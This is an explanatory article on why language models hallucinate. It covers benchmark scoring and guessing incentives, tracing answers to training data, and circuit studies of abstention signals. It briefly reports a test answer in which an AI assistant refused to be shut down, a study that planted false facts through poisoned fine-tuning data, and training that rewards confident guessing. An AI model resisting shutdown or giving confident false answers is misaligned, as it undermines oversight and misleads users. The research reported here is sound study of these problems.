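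The difference is large for the best models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy, with 79 per cent, and net score, with 67. (It was tested at its highest effort setting, with requests flagged as unsafe passed to another Claude model, which is Anthropic's default.) Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of its responses that were wrong, about 12 per cent. It failed to give the right answer to 21 per cent of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57 per cent.

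Two made-up models show how the rate depends on what a model gets right:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Made-up model with less knowledge | 40% | 12% | 48% | 28 | 20% |
| Made-up model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The second model makes as many false statements as Fable 5.2 and answers far fewer questions correctly, but its hallucination rate is much lower. The third model is useless, even though its hallucination rate is perfect.

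Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, 4 per cent. It therefore gives a wrong answer to at most 4 per cent of all questions, compared with Fable's 12 per cent, but it also gets fewer right. Carbon is not among the top three models by net score, and the third-highest score is 64. A model with a 4 per cent hallucination rate would score 64 by answering about 65 per cent of questions correctly, so Carbon cannot get much more than that right.

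Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Fable 5.2 scores higher with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, its score would fall to 43, and Carbon would score higher as long as Carbon got about half of the questions right. A lawyer looking for cases to cite might reasonably choose Carbon, while someone who will check every answer anyway might choose Fable.

The trade-off appears in two older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) compared in September 2026 on the first version of the benchmark. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 per cent, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. As a share of all questions, right answers and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points. The net score was therefore unchanged, but the new model would have scored higher than its predecessor on a leaderboard that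 counted only right answers.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, a widely followed overall ranking. Accuracy counts for 10 per cent of the index and the absence of hallucinations for 5 per cent, so at least one prominent ranking no longer gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score.

But combining the two figures in this way can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more that it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80 per cent, which would add 0.10 points to its index. But the same 12 wrong answers would now be divided by 20 instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise to 60 per cent, which would subtract 0.14 points. Its place in the ranking could therefore fall, even though it made no new errors. A plain penalty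 for each wrong answer does not have this problem.

### What web search changes

A model with web search can look up Santa Anna's dates and does not need to guess them. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly. This is close to the highest possible score, since about 3 per cent of the test's reference answers may be wrong.

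HalluHard is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, academic research and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Except in programming, the model being tested must give a source for every factual claim.

A program then picks five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist, if its details are wrong, or if it does not support what the model wrote. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper as saying that the test covers knowledge that changes over time. The paper is real, but the test requires answers that do not change. For programming, the researchers measure the share of whole answers that contain an invented package, function or command.

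These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

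Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing invented content. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. But 29.5 per cent of Claude's claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's still contained something the source did not support. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedias, which may explain why Claude's sources supported its claims more often.

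A false claim of this kind is hard to notice because the title is real and the link works. Readers have to check the paper itself to learn that it does not contain the finding.

These rates are far higher than those on most other tests, and they are not the chance that a chatbot's next sentence is false. The researchers chose difficult subjects and demanded a source for every claim, and they counted a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination. The automatic judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims that two people had checked, it agreed with them 88 per cent of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

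Errors also spread through the conversations. In the three subjects that required sources, hallucination rates rose in later answers, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the faulty references in a first answer appeared again later. More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 per cent without reasoning to 28.8 per cent with a little, rose to 33.5 per cent at the medium setting and fell to 25.7 per cent at the highest. Claude's rate barely changed. Models that reasoned longer tended to write longer answers with more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

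In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented for the test. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and to give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a model has usually learned a little about a real but obscure work, so a guess has some chance of being right. Scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers encourages guessing most in such cases.

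Even perfect search could not answer every question, because some facts, such as some people's birthdays, have never been published. OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, however large models become and however well they search, so models will always need to be able to abstain.

### Other reasons a trained model may guess

Most popular benchmarks reward guessing, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in finished models comes from this. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare them. Kalai and colleagues did not run this test.

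All the large developers face much the same benchmarks, but their models differ greatly. Google released a model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, while the rate for Anthropic's best model is about 57 per cent. OpenAI followed o4-mini with a model that abstained on most of SimpleQA and scored lower as a result. So developers can resist the incentive to guess when they want to. The incentive does explain well why guessing too much may not harm a model commercially.

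The people who rate answers during post-training may also encourage guessing. Raters who have no time to check a confident answer may well prefer it to "I don't know". Reinforcement learning from human feedback would then make confident answers more probable. This could explain why GPT-4's calibration dropped after reinforcement learning, though so could other effects of post-training.

This explanation resembles that of Kalai and colleagues, since a rating is a kind of score. If raters consistently rank "I don't know" below a plausible answer they have not checked, they create the same incentive as a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that incentive. Developers would also have to give raters the time and sources to check answers, or tell them to prefer an honest "I don't know".

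Another possible cause of hallucination is the example answers that developers use early in post-training. If a person writes an ideal answer that includes an obscure date the model never learned in pretraining, training on that answer still makes the model more likely to produce the date. Over many such examples, the model may learn to supply specific details whether or not it knows them. Fan and colleagues cite work by Sheng-Chieh Lin and others (2024), who found that training on human-written answers can make a model less factual when the answers contain unfamiliar information. This stage involves no scoring rule, so penalties on benchmarks would not directly prevent the problem. Developers could reduce it by first checking which facts the model can already produce and using "I don't know" as the example answer for the rest.

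Later training with rewards may add to the problem. Fan and colleagues also cite Song and others (2025), who warn that this kind of training can make models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. Rewards that count only right answers would have this effect, for the reason Kalai and colleagues give. In this training, the scoring rule affects the model directly, rather than through developers' responses to a leaderboard.

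These causes can all operate in the same model, and they call for different remedies. Penalties for wrong answers are probably the easiest to try, because developers can add them to tests and rewards they already use. They will help only if the model can tell, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be wrong. GPT-5-mini's well-placed abstentions suggest that some models can. However, the four larger models scored below zero, which shows that telling a model the penalty is not always enough.

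## Tracing an answer back to the training text

Rare facts and scoring rules help explain why models give false answers in general, but not where a particular false answer came from. OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Using OLMoTrace, a search tool released in April 2025, Ai2 found the wrong date in examples from the model's post-training. Ai2 then removed statements about cutoff dates from the post-training data of the larger OLMo 2 32B, as Liu (2025) reports in *Going beyond open data*.

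### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens in seconds

OLMoTrace looks for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. Ai2 can offer this because it publishes the text its models train on. For OLMo 2 32B, that text is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples. Reading all of it for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 built an index in advance, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*.

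The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The text "the cat saw the dog" has five positions, one for each word. In sorted order, the texts that start there are "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog". Sorting puts every occurrence of "the" together. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 steps.

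The same search also finds the longest match. Suppose the program looks up the rest of an answer, starting from a certain word, and the corpus does not contain it. The search still ends at the place in the list where that text would have been. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest possible opening with it, so the program only has to compare those two. The tool then works in five steps:

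1. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest matching passage that starts there. A passage may not continue into the next sentence or cut a word in two. The program drops any passage that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To choose them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage. Long passages with unusual words have the lowest products.
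3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the question and answer and gives rare words more weight.

Ai2 tested the tool on 98 conversations, in which answers averaged 458 tokens. The first three steps, which do most of the processing, took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

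### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and his co-authors at Ai2 warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. In *Meet OLMoTrace*, a writer for The AI Economy asked about Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary, and one matching passage led to a document about the Soviet Union. The explanation for the August 2023 cutoff date is much more convincing because the matching examples were also about knowledge cutoffs, but Ai2 says only that the model "may have learned" the date from them. Ai2 does not report retraining the 13B model without those examples, which would have tested this directly.

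A match can also leave open how a model reached its answer. Anthropic had studied how its model, Claude, adds 36 and 59. Ai2 searched its own training data for the sum and found it several times, along with the answer. According to GeekWire, Anthropic had traced Claude's answer to complex processes inside the model, but Ai2's finding raised the possibility that Claude had repeated a memorised answer. The search doesn't show which explanation is right, because Ai2 searched its own data, not Anthropic's, and a model that has trained on a sum may still calculate it.

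Conversely, a document can influence an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because every new name interrupts the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's preliminary reasoning and about 1 per cent were in the decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains some of this difference, but there is still little to trace in the decision, which is the most important part.

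A search of the training text may find nothing that explains an invented fact. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, it probably wasn't repeating a document that said so. A search for "born on 3 July" would find pages about many other people, none of them the source of the error. If the corpus lacks Kalai's real birthday, the relevant evidence is a property of the whole corpus, such as its share of singletons (facts that appear only once).

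Some false answers have a recognisable origin in the training text, even though no document states them. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave Olmo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model, a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The model continued with "Elton John", who was not born there, instead of a correct answer such as "Elvis Crespo". When the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, "Elton John" became even more probable, because he wrote songs for the film.

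To find the words that trigger a false answer, the researchers replace the other words in the prompt at random and record how often the model still gives the same false answer. They start with single tokens and add one at a time, keeping the 20 most effective combinations at each step. Across seven kinds of task, triggers containing half of a prompt's tokens made Olmo-7B repeat the false answer in 42.5 per cent of new prompts on average, compared with 27.5 per cent for the best older method for finding important words.

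They then searched for these triggers in Dolma, the model's public training corpus. Among documents containing a trigger, they measured the share that also contained the words of the false answer. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the answer, which suggests that the model learned these associations from words that often appear in the same documents. The researchers did not remove the documents and retrain the model, so the result does not establish that the documents caused the false answers.

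### What would happen without a document

A training document caused an answer if the answer would have been less probable without it. The obvious test is to retrain the model without that document. For OLMo 2 32B, testing every document this way would take 3.2 billion training runs.

Even with unlimited computing power, the results would be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that chance differences between training runs strongly affect such comparisons. The test can also miss the combined effect of several documents. If 50 documents state the same falsehood, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the 50 together caused the error.

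Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The calculation asks how the finished parameters would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would affect the answer:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

- *z* is the training document, and *θ* is the list of the model's parameters after training.
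- *f*(*θ*) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Its gradient, ∇*f*, lists how quickly this value changes as each parameter increases.
- *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the training penalty on the document, and ∇*L* is its gradient.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table with one row and one column for every parameter. It describes how the slope of the average penalty on the whole corpus changes as the parameters move, and so how strongly the corpus resists a shift. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the document's push into the resulting shift.
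- The small ᵀ means that the calculation multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

In a corpus of *N* documents, adding another copy of *z* changes *f* by about influence(*z*)/*N*. Removing a copy changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and, at its trained value, the slope of the document's penalty is −4, the slope of *f* is 3 and the Hessian is 2. The influence is then −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. With 1,000 documents in the corpus, adding another copy of the document would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by 0.006, making the answer about 0.6 per cent more probable.

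A real model has far too many parameters for this calculation. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible penalty, but developers usually stop earlier.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation practical by replacing *H*⁻¹ with (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹. *G* is a simpler version of the Hessian that treats changes in the network's outputs as proportional to changes in its parameters. Adding *λI* increases each entry on *G*'s diagonal by a constant *λ*, which guarantees an inverse exists. The researchers then used a method called EK-FAC to approximate *G* one layer at a time, building each layer's part mainly from two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.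 For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about three million.

The researchers still needed a gradient for every document they examined. Computing gradients for an entire corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and they would have to repeat it for each question. They therefore either used a word search to select 10,000 candidate documents or processed many questions together so that they could use the same gradients for all of them.

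These changes also mean that the formula predicts the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model that leaves its other outputs almost the same, rather than the result of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match the original question poorly.

### Influence spreads over many documents

Grosse and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The most influential documents had far more influence than typical ones, but no small group of documents accounted for an answer. The researchers concluded that models do not usually produce answers by memorising a handful of passages.

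The kind of document that most influenced the answer also changed with the size of the model. In one test, the answer came from an AI assistant that refused to let people shut it down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, including bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks a departing crew why they cannot stay. It shared few words with the answer, so a word-for-word search would probably have missed it.

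The study covered only part of the pretraining corpus and left out post-training. A year later, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) searched the complete 160-billion-token pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared TrackStar, an improved influence method, with BM25. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, but one more training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer more when TrackStar had chosen the passage. Many of TrackStar's passages did not state the fact and only made a name or a type of answer more familiar. In larger models, the influential passages more often stated the fact.

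### How accurate the estimates are

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models to check the estimates, which most earlier studies of pretraining had avoided doing. They used small GPT-2-style models, one of them trained on English Wikipedia. For facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, they deleted all sentences they could find with both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

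The first Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and the second failed on only 261 of these. It may have got some of the others right from related text, or the filter may have missed sentences that worded the facts differently. For the 261 facts, the deleted sentences mattered, so a good influence method should rank them near the top. But at most 26 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names. For a model trained on another corpus, the figure was 35 per cent.

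Most of the other sentences had some connection to the fact. With one version of the method, two thirds of the top ten contained just one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because a single name counts for more in a very short text. Such sentences may have influenced the model, but a user could not use them to find where it learned the fact.

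In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues investigated why the methods miss relevant documents. They taught a small Qwen model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's success rate in finding them fell from 70 to 45 per cent, and that of *TRAK* (2023), another influence method, fell from about 90 to below 10 per cent. This is a serious weakness for tracing popular misconceptions, which may appear in thousands of documents.

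They found two reasons. The methods average over a whole document, although only a few of its tokens may contain the fact. The methods also give little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, including those from which it has thoroughly learned a fact, because the gradient of the usual penalty, −ln *p*, shrinks as the token's probability *p* approaches 1.

The researchers therefore replaced the penalty with −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which removes the shrinking factor of 1 − *p*, and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. Across six methods, the average success rate rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. They also tested the changes on real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and training again. The improved version of EK-FAC was better at finding documents that the model depended on. Removing the documents it chose lowered accuracy by 46 per cent, compared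 with 30 per cent for the original version.

Plain word search also did well on the invented facts, because the documents contained distinctive words from the questions. *DATE-LM* (2025) attributes BM25's success in several earlier tests to the same kind of overlap, and finds that influence methods do better in its own tests. Newer methods such as MAGIC follow the steps of training more closely and should give better estimates, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that MAGIC needs a lot of computation to trace many answers individually.

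*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on false answers. The researchers gave three models further training on 900 ordinary examples and 100 false ones. In one version the false examples replaced silver with "Na", the symbol for sodium, and in another they replaced Canada with Korea. The models then made the planted error on 78 to 87 per cent of related questions, but never did so after training on clean examples alone, so the false examples as a group had caused the errors.

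The RepT method compares activations instead of gradients for billions of parameters. For each training example, it records the activations at the end of the question and how they would have to change to make the first token of the answer more probable. It then ranks the examples by how closely both records resemble those of the false answer. The table gives the share of the 100 highest-ranked examples that were planted errors. Random choice would give 10 per cent.

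| Model | Silver, influence function | Silver, RepT | Canada, influence function | Canada, RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 94% | 28% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 97% | 39% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 98% | 33% | 88% |

RepT could also pick out the word "Na" within a training example as the source of the error. This was much easier than tracing an error from pretraining, because the planted examples made up a tenth of a tiny data set and all contained the same mistake. RepT ranks examples by similarity, so a high rank does not prove that removing that example would have changed the answer.

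### Models with secret training text

Nobody outside the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can use these methods on those models. OLMoTrace requires the complete training text, and influence functions require the parameters as well. Publishing the parameters alone, as Alibaba does for many Qwen models, is not enough. Some laws require a general description of the training data, but that is not enough either, because the methods work on the documents themselves.

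Researchers can search a public corpus and hope that a company used similar text, but a match does not show that the company's model trained on that document. No match shows even less, since the company may have used text outside the public corpus. In an Ai2 article on knowledge cutoffs, the researcher Marone said that open models gave his team the confidence to say what was or was not in the training data.

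The companies could run such searches themselves. The developers of OLMoTrace say it works for any model whose provider has access to all the training data. They also warn that it can expose copyrighted text and personal information, which gives a company a reason not to offer it to the public.

Even a company with complete records would have trouble tracing answers learned from synthetic text, which another model has generated. Yu and colleagues, for example, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the documents for their invented facts. If Claude had added a mistake of its own and the Qwen model had learned it, a search would lead only to Claude's document. Explaining the mistake would then require tracing it through Claude's training data.

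Reinforcement learning is even harder to trace, because the model trains on answers it generates itself. The data set may contain only questions and a way to check the answers. Unless developers save the generated answers and their rewards, nobody can search them later. Even a complete record might not contain the source of a particular falsehood. If a model was rewarded for guessing when it should have abstained, it could invent a person's birthday as a result of thousands of rewarded guesses about other things, none of which mentioned that person or date.

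## How a familiar name sets off a false answer inside the network

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

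The reply about Batson shows that the model could abstain, so a missing fact cannot fully explain the error about Karpathy. Searching the training text could show how often each name appears, but not how the network produced an answer for one and an apology for the other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to follow that process inside the model.

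### From activations to a graph of causes

Each transformer layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and neurons. On the usual view, which Cammarata disputes, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Circuit tracing replaces them with features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to a concept a person would recognise, such as a sport or a famous player. It works in five steps:

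1. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of Claude's neurons. It has 30 million features, and only a few are active at any one time.
2. They label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it. If the passages all mention Michael Jordan, it is a Michael Jordan feature.
3. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the score of the next token. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of −3 to another feature, for example, lowers it by 6. The resulting network of causes is an attribution graph.
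4. They remove the parts of the graph that hardly affect the output, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. They go back to Claude itself, force a group of features up or down, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the imitation, which might reach the same output as Claude in a different way. The imitation is also incomplete. Where its activations differ from Claude's, the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference but have no interpretation. The researchers also copy the attention pattern from Claude for each prompt instead of imitating attention.

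### An abstention signal that is on by default

The researchers compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about Michael Batkin, a person they had invented. Outside the chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as a pretrained model might. But in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

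The graph for the start of that apology shows two competing paths. In one, features related to sport raise the scores of various sports as possible next words. The other, stronger path runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks information. Features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant activate this group directly, so the signal to abstain appears to be on by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen that signal, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

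Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

If this account is right, changing the features by hand should make the model invent a sport for Batkin or abstain on Jordan. The table gives the results, with the strength of each change as a multiple of the features' ordinary activation:

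| Person | Change | First word of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of a refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" raised (+5×) | "Chess", 51%; start of a refusal, 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" suppressed (−10×) | "Chess", 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" suppressed (−20×) | "Chess", 88%; start of a refusal, 1% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" raised (+20×) | Start of a refusal, 54%; "Basketball", 34% |
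| Jordan | "Unknown name" raised (+20×) | "Basketball", 99% |

When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Most of these results fit the account well, but the last row does not. According to the graph, raising the "unknown name" features should have made the model abstain when asked about Jordan, but it had almost no effect. The changes also had to be many times larger than any that occur normally. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

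### Why Claude named a paper for Karpathy

The graph for Batson looked much like the one for Batkin, with the "can't answer" features active and the "known answer" features inactive. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features by hand, the model made up a paper and attributed it to him.

For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the signal to abstain. When the researchers reduced these features' activity enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to name a paper.

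The researchers could produce the error for Batson and remove it for Karpathy, which is good evidence about why the model answered at all but weaker evidence about why it chose that title. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that once the model was going to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a reasonable guess about a deep learning researcher.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such errors to a "misfire" that can occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite describe the Karpathy case, where the model evidently had enough information to pick a paper from the right field but lacked the specific fact in the question. The signal seems to depend on how familiar the person is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can name one of his papers. The researchers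 are unsure whether it reflects anything deeper than a guess based on the name.

A signal of this kind could help explain why Fan and colleagues found that models gave more false answers about obscure real works than about invented ones. An obscure title may be just familiar enough to turn off the signal to abstain. This is a conjecture, because Fan and colleagues did not examine activations.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

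In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model on facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, because a model can guess a fact correctly, or know an entity but get the few tested facts wrong.

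The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They scored each feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90 per cent of known players and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked the features by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs to find those that worked for every kind of entity.

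The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
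| the "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features tend to be right but are far from reliable. In both Gemma models, the "unknown" feature failed to activate for nearly half of the new songs. Some titles may reuse familiar phrases, and some may have been in the training text.

The researchers found almost no correlation in ordinary web text between the features' activity and how predictable a word is. They checked because famous names are easier to predict than obscure ones, so predictability could have been a simpler explanation for what the features respond to.

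To test whether the features affect behaviour, they changed the activations while the chat versions of the models answered questions. If *x* is the list of activations at a position and *d* is the feature's direction, the changed list is

*x* + *αd*,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. They used 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B abstain on almost all of them. Adding the "known" direction made it abstain slightly less often than usual, and in one example it invented an answer about Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's parameters so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction, abstentions fell sharply.

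As with Claude, the changes to the activations were large. In Gemma 2 2B, the added direction was about twice their size. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. With *α* at 400, it replied that it could find no information about him, but at 900 it began to discuss a footballer called "Leo Barnhart". The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama 3.1 8B, adding the "known" direction did not reduce abstentions.

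The researchers found these directions with autoencoders trained on the pretrained version of Gemma, which had no chat training. The same directions also controlled when the chat version declined to answer. This suggests that pretraining had already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and that post-training connected it to a new response, "I don't know". The links in Claude between chat formatting and the "can't answer" features would fit this account, since a pretrained model has little reason to treat chats differently from other text.

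Ferrando and colleagues also found evidence that the signal may interfere with recalling facts, as well as encourage the model to decline to answer. Gemma's later layers contain attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. These heads give more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced that weight even for known names. In Gemma 2 9B, though, the top "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

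Models sometimes answer even when a name is unfamiliar. *PHANTOMBENCH* found models explaining terms nobody had ever used. The kind of fact requested also seems to matter. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on invented subjects and 15 types of fact. Some types are "linear", meaning that roughly the same simple transformation takes the network from any subject to its answer. The more linear the type, the more often models made up an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This may be because such a transformation produces an answer for any subject, including one the model has no information about.

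### When the signal to abstain comes too late

Claude's default may not be typical. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten newer open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before each model produced its first token, they calculated

margin = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention).

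A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6 per cent of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model did next.

The margin is essentially the sum of contributions from every attention head and every block of neurons, so the researchers could trace it through the network. In a typical model, about 5 per cent of these parts had a clear causal effect on the decision. On average, the parts that favoured answering came earlier than those that favoured abstaining. Contributions favoured an answer through the first 80 per cent of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. The later layers reversed the balance on those questions, but on others their correction was too weak to do so.

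Strengthening the parts that favour abstention reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 per cent, but it also raised unnecessary abstentions on answerable ones from 32 to 42 per cent. A better method left the model unchanged and trained a small separate network, using the parts' contributions as input. Its decisions to answer or abstain were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the sign of the margin, and unnecessary abstentions fell to 13 per cent. The parts therefore hold useful information about whether a question can be answered, and some of it is lost when the model adds up their contributions.

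In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the signal to abstain is on by default and a familiar name turns it off, whereas in these ten models the push to answer builds up first. The studies used different models, methods and questions, and few of the questions in the newer study depend on whether a name is familiar. Their results do not contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that every chatbot works like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

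### Wrong answers when the right one is decodable

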